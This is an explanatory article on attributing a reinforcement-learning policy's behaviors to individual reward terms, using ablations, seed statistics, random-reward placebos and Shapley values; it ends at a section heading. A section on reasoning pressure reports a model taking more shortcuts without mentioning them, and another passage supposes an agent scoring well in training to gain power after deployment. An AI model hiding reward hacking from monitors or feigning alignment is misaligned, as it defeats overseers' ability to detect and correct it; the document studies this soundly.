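# Attributing a trained policy's behavior to the terms of its reward

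## Composite rewards and what it means for one term to drive a behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule assigns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers use the method to make robots walk, to drive simulated cars and to teach language models to reason. One score rarely covers everything they want. A walking robot should go where its operator steers it, but it should also stay level, limit the strain on its motors and lift its feet, so the engineers score each of these separately and add the scores. When the trained robot does something notable, such as hopping on three legs, they want to know which score is responsible.

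The sum is a composite reward, and each summand is a reward term:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wn·rn

The weight wi is a fixed number that multiplies term ri before the terms are summed. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives task progress, control cost and smoothness as typical components and allows any function to combine them; the weighted sum is the simplest such function. *CARO* (2026), a paper on four-legged robots, uses fourteen terms, including a reward of weight 1.0 for matching the commanded velocity, a penalty of weight 10 for pushing a joint past its limit, and a penalty of weight 0.00000025 on squared joint acceleration. The largest of these weights is forty million times the smallest, but that ratio is a poor guide to importance because the terms have different units. A squared acceleration can reach the thousands, while a joint exceeds its limit by a fraction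 of a radian.

Rewards for language models tend to have fewer terms. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek describes a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy term and a format term. The accuracy term rewarded correct answers, and the format term rewarded putting the reasoning between designated tags. The model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek gave its successor an additional reward term equal to the proportion of words in the target language.

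### From a reward to a policy

A policy is the rule that training produces. It gives a probability π(a | s) for every action a in every situation s. For a language model the situation is the prompt, and a whole response can count as one action. The return is the total reward that the policy collects over an episode,

G = R0 + γ·R1 + γ²·R2 + …

where Rt is the composite reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training tries to raise the expected return, J(π) = E[G].

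Many algorithms do this with a policy gradient: they move the policy's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which is

∇J = E[ ∇log π(a | s) · A(s, a) ]

Here ∇log π(a | s) is the direction that increases the probability of action a, and the advantage A(s, a) sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after action a and V is the policy's average return from the same situation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasizes that subtracting a baseline such as V changes the noise in the update but not its expected value. In a composite reward, any amount that a term gives equally to every action in a situation therefore cancels out of the advantage.

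Estimating V usually takes another neural network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm that does without one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each of them, and computes the advantage of response j by group normalization:

Aj = (Rj − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Some policies learn from groups of responses, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did with groups of 16. When the reward has several terms, the common practice is to add them and normalize the total within the group. *GDPO* (2026) shows that this loses information. If a group has two responses and the reward has two terms that each equal 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. A response that satisfies both terms is therefore reinforced no more strongly than a response that satisfies only one.

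The last ingredient is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy π0, which is typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

J(π) = E[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π0), with KL(π ‖ π0) = E[log π − log π0]

where both averages run over the responses of π and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong without it: the optimal language model puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, however small that text's lead. Developers choose very different strengths. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1.

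### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who asks which term is responsible for a behavior may want to know how much each term contributed to the score, how much each contributed to the training update, or what the policy would have done without a given term. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. The answers can differ greatly, as they do for a language model for mental-health assessment.

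The reward in *Mental-R1* (2026) has two terms. The format term is +α if the response contains each required tag exactly once and in the right order, and −α otherwise. The answer term is +η for a correct assessment and −η for a wrong one, where the weight η is larger for rare diagnoses and small datasets. If, after some training, every response in a group has the correct format, the format term adds its maximum, +α, to every score. It then contributes nothing to the update, because subtracting the group mean removes any amount that all responses share. *Mental-R1* points out that η then cancels too, because doubling it doubles both the distance of each reward from the mean and the standard deviation that divides it.

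The format term had its effect early in training and no longer contributes to the updates, but the model still writes the tags. If the model would not have learned to write them in order without that reward, the format term is responsible for them. A developer who looked only at late updates would conclude that the term had no effect, and one who looked only at the score might credit it with improvements in diagnosis that it had little to do with.

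A term can also change the trained policy without changing the optimal one. For example, adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, at least when the agent cannot change the length of its episodes, but it can disrupt training. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports experiments with such constants, using agents that defend simulated computer networks. The agents were trained with a standard implementation of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which the policy and the value estimate share one cap on the size of their updates. A constant c shifts the target of the value estimate by c/(1 − γ), which is a hundred times c when γ is 0.99. The resulting value errors use up most of the cap, so the policy can barely update and learning becomes highly ineffective. The researchers had to give the policy and the value estimate separate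 networks and separate caps before they could compare the shifted rewards. GRPO has no value network, so it avoids this particular problem, but the case shows that a term's effect on the optimal policy is not enough to predict its effect on the trained one.

Only the question of what the policy would have done without the term is causal in the sense that matters when considering a change to the reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that users should not assume causal relationships when an explanation of a trained agent provides only correlations.

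### Fixing the behavior first

"What the policy would have done" is still too vague to compute, because a reward term may increase one of the policy's behaviors and decrease another. To attribute a behavior to a term, we first have to specify the behavior and define a numerical measure of it.

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavior measure as any function m that takes a policy and returns a number, with a larger number for a policy that exhibits the behavior more strongly. The definition draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of behavior as a disposition, a tendency to act in certain ways in certain conditions. The paper takes four properties of behavior from Ryle's account. Behavior consists of actions that the agent tends to choose, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and has a scope outside which the agent's actions are irrelevant to it.

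The example measures average a function of the policy's action probabilities over a fixed set of situations. Tailgating is measured as the average probability that the policy does not choose to slow down when another car is close ahead. Sycophancy in a chatbot is measured as the average probability of the reply "You're right to push back" over a set of prompts. Because the situations do not depend on the policy, each measure can be recomputed for a new policy without new simulations, and it can be differentiated with respect to the policy's parameters.

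This needs saying partly because research on explaining reinforcement learning has mostly focused on other questions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. A recurring behavior fits none of these categories well. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that answers a tenth of all requests with the same song. No single recommendation is a mistake, so explaining single actions doesn't reveal the problem, and an explanation of the whole policy obscures it by covering everything else the recommender does.

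The other reason is that the choice of measure can change the answer. Rachum and colleagues trained a driving agent on a simulated four-lane highway with three reward terms: −1 for a collision, 0.4 times a normalized speed, and 0.1 times a lane index that is highest in the rightmost lane. In the first million timesteps the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. The score reached 0.85 by four million timesteps, after which the agent learned to speed up and collisions became more frequent again. Someone who measures slowing behind other cars in the early phase will suspect the collision penalty, while someone who measures risky maneuvers in the late phase will suspect the speed term. The researchers also attribute the late behavior to the speed term, because the extra speed added more reward than the extra crashes took away. This explanation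 is plausible, but it rests on comparing the parts of the return. They did not train an agent without the speed term, and their paper sets out a problem without implementing any method of explanation.

A measure can also mislead when we use it to compare policies. Suppose m is the probability of changing lanes when the car ahead is 20 meters away. A policy that overtakes just as often as another but waits until the gap is 10 meters will get a misleadingly low score. Worse, a policy may never reach some of the chosen situations, and its behavior in situations it never met in training can be arbitrary. Rachum and colleagues raise both difficulties. Both matter more when the two policies were trained on different rewards, since such policies may well end up in different situations.

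### Behavioral influence

With m in hand, the question about a term has an exact form. The behavioral influence of term i on the behavior that m measures is

influence of i = m(policy trained on all terms) − m(policy trained without term i)

Both policies start from the same model and are trained the same way, except that one reward omits term i. A positive result means the term increased the behavior, and a negative result means it reduced the behavior. Training involves chance, so each side of the subtraction should be an average over several runs.

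Rachum and colleagues note that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, according to research on explanation. Oxygen is a cause of every barn fire, but it does not explain why one barn burned while others nearby did not. The definition of behavioral influence fits this pattern closely, since it compares how the policy behaves with how it would have behaved if the developers had left the term out. A term's influence therefore depends on the other terms, which stay in the reward in both cases and may encourage the same behavior on their own.

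Other authors use "influence" for related concepts. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines the influence of a computation inside the network as the degree to which it is counterfactually responsible for the system's actions. This applies the same idea to a part of the trained network instead of a term of the reward. MacGlashan and colleagues use an influence metric for reward terms, which they compute from separate value estimates for each term, without retraining.

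Behavioral influence is a fact about training history, so it does not show that the policy pursues the term as a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Without the coin term, the reward would have been zero everywhere and the agent would have had nothing to learn from, so its habit of running to the end is due entirely to that term, even though the policy does not pursue the coin.

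The same group found a similar pattern in a task where the agent was rewarded only for opening chests and needed keys to open them. Keys were scarce in training. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which gained it nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was rewarded only for visiting colored spheres in the correct order but learned to follow a partner. It kept following even when the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order and the reward became negative. In each case, the reward term was correct and undoubtedly influenced the trained policy, but it poorly described what the policy pursued.

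The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* generalizes this, arguing that reward instills habits of computation in an agent during training and that the agent need not come to value reward itself. Not everyone expects this to hold for very capable systems, but behavioral influence is the same whichever side is right. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that rates responses. Several quite different motivations would earn the maximum reward. The agent might seek reward as such, want power after deployment and score well to get it, or have a patchwork of narrow habits that happen to fit the training tasks. All three would produce the same behavior in training, so a measure m taken over training situations could not distinguish them. The follow-up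 essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that their behavior after deployment could differ radically. A developer who cares about deployment should therefore choose situations for m that resemble it.

### A model with two answers

A small example makes it possible to compare methods of attribution by calculation, with no training runs at all. A language model receives one prompt and can give a short answer or a long one. Before training it gives each half of the time. Its reward has four terms, all with weight 1:

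| Reward term | Short answer | Long answer | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Brevity | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| User rating | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Completeness | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 16 | 11 | 5 |

Training includes a KL penalty of strength β = 1 toward the starting model, and it runs until the policy is optimal. For this kind of objective the optimum has a known form, which Korbak and colleagues write as

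π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where y is a response and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its starting probability, times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it for themselves.

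With two answers the derivation takes two lines. Let p be the probability of the short answer. The objective is

16p + 11(1 − p) − [ p·ln(2p) + (1 − p)·ln(2(1 − p)) ]

and setting its derivative to zero gives 5 − ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) carries out the same steps for any number of responses, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. The quantity ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of a short answer. It comes to 5, which means odds of about 148 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%.

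The penalty makes the sizes of the terms matter. Without it, the optimal policy would always give the short answer, even if the totals were 11.01 and 11. A penalty strength of 0.001 on these raw scores would have nearly the same effect as no penalty. The example is idealized, because real training stops short of the optimum, GRPO rescales the rewards first, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which moved the starting point.

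The behavior measure m, the rate of short answers, rises from 50% to 99.3%, and the task is to divide those 49.3 percentage points among the four terms. This would be trivial in log-odds, where each term contributes a fixed amount and 0 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Percentage points don't add up this way. The first unit of log-odds raises the rate from 50% to 73.1%, while the fifth raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The number of points a term contributes therefore depends on how far the other terms have already moved the rate.

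Only the format term is easy to attribute. It contributes 10 of the short answer's 16 points, more than all the other terms together, but it gives both answers the same score and so cancels out of every advantage. Without it, the totals would be 6 and 1, and the trained model would end at the same 99.3%. Brevity and user rating are harder to attribute because they add equal amounts to the same answer, and completeness is harder because it favors the other answer.

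## Retraining with a term removed

The definition of behavioral influence compares two trained policies, so the direct way to measure it is to train both. This kind of experiment is called an ablation, and leave-one-out retraining is the version that removes each reward term in turn. The developer first fixes the behavior measure m, because someone who checks twenty measures afterwards will usually find one that changed. They then remove one term and retrain with the same starting checkpoint, prompts or simulated environments, number of steps, KL penalty, and weights on the remaining terms. They do several runs for each version of the reward, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The estimate of the influence should come with an interval that reflects how much the results vary across seeds.

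The model with two answers doesn't require runs with different random seeds, because a formula gives its optimum. Retraining without a term amounts to subtracting that term's contribution from the log-odds and converting the result into a rate. The influences below come from unrounded rates.

| Reward used in training | Log-odds of a short answer | Rate of short answers | Influence of what is missing (points) |
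|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 5 | 99.3% | – |
| Without format | 5 | 99.3% | 0 |
| Without brevity | 2 | 88.1% | 11.3 |
| Without user rating | 2 | 88.1% | 11.3 |
| Without completeness | 6 | 99.8% | −0.4 |
| Without brevity and user rating | −1 | 26.9% | 72.4 |

The four single influences add up to 22.1 points, less than half of the 49.3-point rise in the rate from training. Yet removing brevity and user rating together lowers the rate by 72.4 points, more than the whole rise, because the remaining reward favors the long answer.

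### Redundant terms

Brevity and user rating are redundant causes because either one alone brings the rate most of the way to its ceiling. Removing one term lowers the rate by 11.3 points, and removing the other as well lowers it by a further 61.2, whichever is removed first. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two people each throw a stone hard enough to break a window, the window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown.

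Larger terms make the problem worse. Suppose brevity and user rating each gave the short answer an advantage of 10 instead of 3. Removing either one would lower the rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point, so a developer who tested one term at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would still lower the rate to 26.9%.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the starting model almost never gave short answers, with log-odds of −5, and the reward had only two terms, brevity and user rating, each adding 3 to the log-odds. Training would raise the log-odds to 1 and the rate from 0.7% to 73.1%, a gain of 72.4 points. Removing either term would leave the log-odds at −2 and the rate at 11.9%, a loss of 61.2 points. The two influences would then add up to 122.4 points, far more than the total gain. Each term adds as much to the log-odds as before, but because the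 behavior starts out rare instead of common, each raises the rate much more when the other is also present.

All of these figures are correct. A developer who is thinking of dropping only the brevity term needs the 11.3 figure. But the effects of single removals can't be treated as shares of a total, because they need not add up to it. Averaging a term's effect over sets of other terms gives shares that do add up, but it requires many more training runs.

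A precaution that takes less compute is to remove only suspicious pairs of terms. Testing every pair is practical for four terms, which form 6 pairs, but hardly practical for the fourteen terms of the quadruped reward in *CARO*, which form 91. Records from the full-reward run can narrow the choice, since two terms are candidates if they rise and fall together across responses to the same prompt, as brevity and user rating do perfectly in the example.

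### What takes the term's place

Removing a term usually means setting it to zero, but a developer can also replace it with its mean, a constant. For a language model trained with GRPO on whole responses, the choice makes no difference, because a constant added to every response's reward cancels out. For an agent that controls the length of its episodes, it can matter a great deal. Suppose a robot's energy term averages −0.2 per step, and the robot can deliver a package in 50 steps or in 100. With the term set to zero, the reward penalizes neither energy use nor time. With a constant −0.2 per step, energy use still goes unpenalized, but the slow delivery earns 10 less than the fast one, ignoring discounting. If the robot is slow only when the term is set to zero, then the term kept it fast through its average level, not through the way it varied with effort. Setting the term to zero measures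 behavioral influence as defined here, while using the constant helps explain where that influence came from.

Another choice concerns the other weights. Some rewards have weights that must sum to one, so removing a term raises the rest. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, sort the terms of a robot's reward into two groups and combine them as

r = (1 − w)·r_task + w·r_behavior

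where the task group rewards progress on the job and the behavior group covers such matters as smoothness and effort. They chose this form to keep the overall size of the reward stable. Lowering w from 0.25 to 0 removes the behavior terms, but it also raises the weight of the task terms from 0.75 to 1.

With a KL penalty of fixed strength, such rescaling can make a term appear to have an influence it doesn't have. If we remove the format term from the two-answer model and multiply the other three by 4/3, so that the weights still sum to 4, the log-odds rise from 5 to 6.67 and the rate of short answers rises by half a point. The format term then seems to have discouraged short answers, even though it gives both answers the same score. Rescaling has a larger effect when we remove the brevity term, reducing that term's measured influence from 11.3 points to 5.8.

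GRPO automatically rescales rewards by dividing by their standard deviation. When only two totals are possible, as in the two-answer model, the size of the gap between them does not affect the advantages. Removing brevity shrinks the gap from 5 to 2 but leaves every advantage unchanged, so GRPO would train the same policy with or without brevity, given the same seed. Leave-one-out retraining would then assign no influence to brevity or to user rating, although removing both would reverse the sign of every advantage. Real responses earn many different totals, which weakens the effect, but GRPO still tends to compensate for a missing term by amplifying the remaining ones.

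Freitag and colleagues found that the timing of when terms are added also matters. They trained simulated robot arms on four tasks, such as picking up a cube, with behavior terms that discouraged jerky motion, high effort and abrupt changes of action. One set of agents trained on the full reward from the beginning, with w at 0.25. Another trained on the task terms alone until its progress leveled off, and then w rose gradually from 0 to 0.25. Both sets finished on the same reward, but the first succeeded 62.1% of the time and the second 97.6%. The difference was smaller for a mobile robot, at 52.4% against 65.8%.

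The researchers attribute this result to behavior terms discouraging exploration. An agent penalized for every movement may learn to stand still before it discovers which movements earn reward. Most comparisons use three seeds per setting, but a gap of 35 points is hard to explain by chance. The remedy has limits, since with w at 0.75 both sets of robot arms ended with success rates near zero.

Removing a term from the start of training measures what the policy would have done without it, while removing it late measures only whether the policy still depends on it. In this experiment, removing the behavior terms from the start shows whether they kept the agent from learning the task. Removing them late, from an agent that already stands still, might change little, because the agent has not learned what to do instead. Late removal may also change little when the term taught the model a behavior.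 For example, a model that has learned to write Mental-R1's tags may keep writing them after the format term is removed. Late removal does take less compute, because all the runs can share the first part of their training.

### Chance differences between runs

Two runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different policies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues found that comparisons on Atari video games were often too uncertain to support the published conclusions because they rested on a handful of runs. They recommended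 reporting intervals instead of single averages.

A standard formula shows how many runs a removal needs. Let s be the standard deviation of m between runs with the same reward, and d the influence that the developer wants to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the reward needs about

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(s/d)² ≈ 15.7·(s/d)²

runs. Suppose s is 5 percentage points. Brevity's influence of 11.3 points then requires 3.1 runs by the formula, and 5 in practice, because so few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. An influence of 5 points requires about 16 runs, and one of 2 points about 98. Completeness, at 0.4 points, would require some 2,450. That last figure is too pessimistic, because rates close to 100% have little room to vary, but even with a spread of half a point the developer would need 25 runs with the term and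 25 without it.

With three runs of each, which is common in robotics papers, the 95% interval extends about 2.27·s on either side of the estimate. For s = 5 that is 11.3 points, which is also the size of brevity's influence, so an experiment this small would miss the brevity term about half the time. It would also overestimate smaller influences when it detected them. A true influence of 5 points can typically reach significance only if chance makes the estimate more than twice that size.

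Testing many terms also raises the chance of a false alarm. If none of the terms matters, fourteen independent tests at the 5% level have about an even chance of producing at least one. The tests in leave-one-out retraining are not independent, because every comparison uses the same full-reward runs. If those runs show the behavior unusually strongly by chance, every term will seem to encourage it. The full reward therefore needs more runs than each reduced reward, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of terms.

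Retraining is expensive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward had only an accuracy term and a format term, took 101,000 GPU hours to train, which *DeepSeek-R1* values at $202,000 under an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training five policies with the full reward, five without the accuracy term and five without the format term would cost about $3 million. The developer could use the same fifteen policies to study any number of behaviors. Still, few developers will pay that much for a large model, and most published experiments that remove a term use small models and few runs.

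### Removals in practice

DeepSeek tested its language-consistency reward in this way on a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full-size one. The smaller model started from the same kind of data as DeepSeek-R1 and also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. Its language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. Performance on mathematics was comparable in the two runs, but coding was slightly worse with the reward. The reward thus preserved consistency that the rest of the training was eroding. Comparing the final model with the starting model would not have revealed this, because the consistency of the model trained with the reward hardly changed.

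*Think Natively* (2025) reports a more extreme result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was supposed to answer in the language of the question. Without the language-consistency reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. Removing both this reward and a second one, which used the model's own English responses as a reference, gave the lowest performance of all. Joint removals like this can reveal redundancy, but most ablation tables omit them.

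The format reward in the two-answer model is inert, but other format rewards may not be. *DeepDive* (2025) describes a language model that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many turns. Its developers trained it with and without a strict format reward, under otherwise identical settings, and measured accuracy every 40 training steps. Accuracy stayed near 8% without the reward, but climbed steadily with it and remained about 2 points higher. Unlike the model in the example, a model that often breaks the format gets a training signal from such a reward, and learning to keep to the format may help it learn other things. The evidence is modest because 2 points is only about five of the 266 test questions, and the repeated measurements are not independent, since they come from the same two runs on the same questions.

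#### An all-or-nothing reward for diagnosis

*TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) trained a language model to find out why an online advertising campaign's results had changed. A simulator plants either one hidden cause or none in the campaign's data, and the model investigates by querying a database. For some causes, the model must also name the affected segment, such as mobile users in the United States. The reward has three terms. A graded term (weight 0.65) requires the right cause and gives partial credit for an incomplete segment, an all-or-nothing term (weight 0.30) is awarded only for a completely correct diagnosis, and a format term has weight 0.05.

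The researchers ran reinforcement learning with and without the all-or-nothing term, starting from the same model, which had already learned from example investigations. They measured behavior by the percentage of completely correct diagnoses.

| Test cases | Starting model | Trained without the term | Trained with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 235 | 63.7 | 59.6 | 75.7 |
| Segment with one attribute (115) | 71 | 67 | 92 |
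| Segment with two attributes (49) | 4 | 0 | 27 |
| No planted cause (20) | 76 | 64 | 49 |

The all-or-nothing term has an estimated influence of 16.1 points on the overall score, and without it reinforcement learning left the model slightly worse than it began. This is striking because the term is awarded exactly when the graded term is at its maximum, so a policy that could always identify the right diagnosis would act the same with or without it. The term changes the relative value of a partly correct answer. When a segment has two attributes, naming only one of them earns three quarters of the graded reward. With the graded term alone, going from a half-right segment to an exact one therefore adds only a third as much reward as going from a wrong cause to a half-right segment. With the all-or-nothing term included, the two steps add almost the same amount.

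Even if we count each test case as a single observation, the choice of cases makes the 16.1-point gain uncertain by only about 8 points either way. But Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much results vary between seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds were 5 points, two runs with the same reward would often differ by several points, and would differ by more than 14 about one time in twenty. The gain is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The paper also doesn't say how the researchers weighted the other two terms after removing this one.

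The last row of the table shows a possible side effect of the term. The model trained with it more often reported a cause when there was none, and its accuracy on these cases was 49%, compared with 64% without the term. These figures come from twenty cases with five answers each. Treating all hundred answers as independent gives an interval of about 14 points either side of the difference, which barely excludes zero, and treating the five answers to a case as one observation widens it to about 30. The all-or-nothing term also rewards a correct report of no cause as much as any other correct diagnosis, so it creates no obvious incentive to report causes that don't exist. And when Sun and colleagues added a weak KL penalty toward the starting model, which scored 76% on these cases, accuracy dropped further, to 30%. A pull toward a more accurate model should not lower accuracy, so chance may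 account for much of the difference in this row.

#### A reward for code without bugs

*GDPO* includes a comparison that adds a term instead of removing one. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems, with one reward for the share of tests its code passed and another for correct solutions within a length limit. In a second version, they added a bug reward of 1 for code that ran without errors. They trained each version with two algorithms, GRPO and their own GDPO, which normalizes each term separately before adding the terms together. The table shows the percentage-point changes that came with the bug reward on four sets of programming problems.

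| Problem set | Code with bugs: GRPO | Code with bugs: GDPO | Tests passed: GRPO | Tests passed: GDPO | Over the length limit: GRPO | Over the length limit: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | −4.7 | −4.7 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +6.0 | +3.5 |
| Codecontests | −10.2 | −10.7 | +2.4 | −0.2 | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| Codeforces | −4.5 | −3.8 | +1.4 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −4.8 |
| Taco | −7.7 | −8.2 | −0.7 | −3.3 | +2.9 | −0.2 |

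The bug reward's influence on bugs is negative everywhere and nearly the same under both algorithms. It is smaller than the total improvement in training, which is another case of redundancy. On Codecontests, 29.7% of the original model's programs had bugs. Training with GDPO reduced this to 13.2% without the bug reward, presumably because a program that crashes fails tests, and to 2.5% with it. The bug reward's influence was therefore a reduction of 10.7 points, and a developer who credited it with the whole drop of 27.2 points would overstate its influence by more than a factor of two.

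The other columns are less consistent. With the bug reward, the test pass rate was higher on three of the four problem sets under GRPO and lower on all four under GDPO. The reward's effect on pass rate may therefore depend on the learning algorithm, although the differences are small enough to be chance. The researchers averaged five runs in their tool-use experiments but report no repeats for this comparison. The eight comparisons of bug rates also come from only four trained models, so they are not independent. Both algorithms keep the overall size of the advantages roughly fixed, so adding a term weakens the existing ones, which may explain some of the changes in pass rate and length.

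### Random rewards as a placebo

Retraining without a term shows how the policy behaves in its absence, but not whether the information in the term was responsible for the difference or whether any reward would have had the same effect. Medical trials address a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo, and random rewards can serve the same purpose in reinforcement learning.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with a reward assigned at random regardless of the model's answers. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for a reward that checked the answers. The model often reasoned by writing computer code that it could not run, and the frequency of this behavior rose from 65% to over 90%, even under rewards unrelated to correctness. Llama and OLMo models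 did not show comparable gains from random rewards.

A random reward should have no effect on average, since it is as likely to reinforce one response as another. The researchers traced the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each word. The limit affects likely and unlikely words differently, and the resulting bias strengthens what the model already tends to do. When they disabled clipping, the gains from random rewards disappeared. The code habit therefore came from the model's earlier training, and reinforcement learning amplified it.

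Later work cast doubt on the accuracy gains. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first part of MATH-500 problems and found that it could often complete the rest word for word, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized, accurate rewards improved performance and random ones did not. So random rewards probably helped the model retrieve answers it had already seen. The random-reward result still matters for attribution, because a developer who had trained only with accurate rewards and tested only on MATH-500 would have credited those rewards with the entire improvement.

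A developer can easily construct a placebo for a single term by shuffling its values among the responses to the same prompt. This preserves the term's average and spread but removes its connection to what the model did. The difference between policies trained with the full reward and with the shuffled version measures the effect of the information in the term. The difference between policies trained with the shuffled version and with the term removed measures the effect of the added noise, which can be considerable under GRPO. If the shuffled term varies as much as all the others combined, it increases the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4 and so weakens the signal from the others by nearly 30%.

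### Shortcuts in written reasoning

A training run at Google shows how much a verdict can depend on the behavior measure. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google analyzed an existing small run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The analysis covered shortcuts, which are solutions that earn reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures from the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

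If m is the frequency of words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning, the pressure seems to have worked, because that frequency fell by 61% during training. If m is the frequency of features that typically mark a shortcut in the solutions, the model got worse, because these became 26% more common. The result is most worrying if m measures concealment, because the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. If we read the 26% as an increase in the number of shortcuts, then silent shortcuts became about four times as common, while those that the model mentioned declined by only a tenth.

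All of these changes occurred within one run, so they don't yet establish a cause. Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This comparison is close to a leave-one-out experiment, except that it hid the reasoning instead of removing a reward term. It supports the conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. Attributing the rise in shortcuts to the same pressure would require comparing the shortcuts themselves across the two runs, since a model can also discover more of them by training for longer.

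## Shapley values over reward terms

Training raised the rate of short answers by 49.3 points, but under leave-one-out retraining, brevity and user rating account for only 11.3 points each. Dividing the whole rise among the reward terms requires a rule for sharing out effects that depend on each other. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published such a rule in 1953 for games in which several players earn a payoff together.

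The players are the reward terms. The payoff v(S) of a set S of terms is the behavior measure m of a policy trained only on the terms in S, from the same starting model and with the same KL penalty. The full set of terms gives the fully trained policy. The empty set gives the starting model, because training with the KL penalty alone leaves the model unchanged.

Now imagine adding the terms one at a time and training a fresh policy after each addition. A term's marginal contribution is the change in m when it joins, which depends on the terms already present. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all the orders in which the terms could join:

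φi = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of terms that excludes i, and n is the number of terms. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the terms in S come before i. Leave-one-out retraining uses only the orderings in which i comes last.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the formula with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, so any two parties together have a majority. If the parties join a coalition in random order, each is equally likely to complete the majority, so each has a Shapley value of one third. A party's number of seats is therefore a poor guide to its power, much as a reward term's weight is a poor guide to its importance.

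### What the axioms demand

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to v(all terms) − v(no terms), which is 49.3 points in the two-answer model. Symmetry requires equal shares for terms that make the same difference to every set, as brevity and user rating do. Nullity requires a share of zero for a term that makes no difference to any set, such as format. Without nullity, the 49.3 points could be divided equally, which would satisfy the other three axioms but credit format with 12.3 points.

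The linearity axiom applies to the behavior measure m. If m is the average of the short-answer rate on coding prompts and the short-answer rate on casual prompts, a term's share of the change in m must be the average of its shares for the two kinds of prompt. The axiom does not apply to the terms' weights. Doubling a term's weight generally won't double its share, because the weight affects the policy through training.

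### Dividing the 49.3 points

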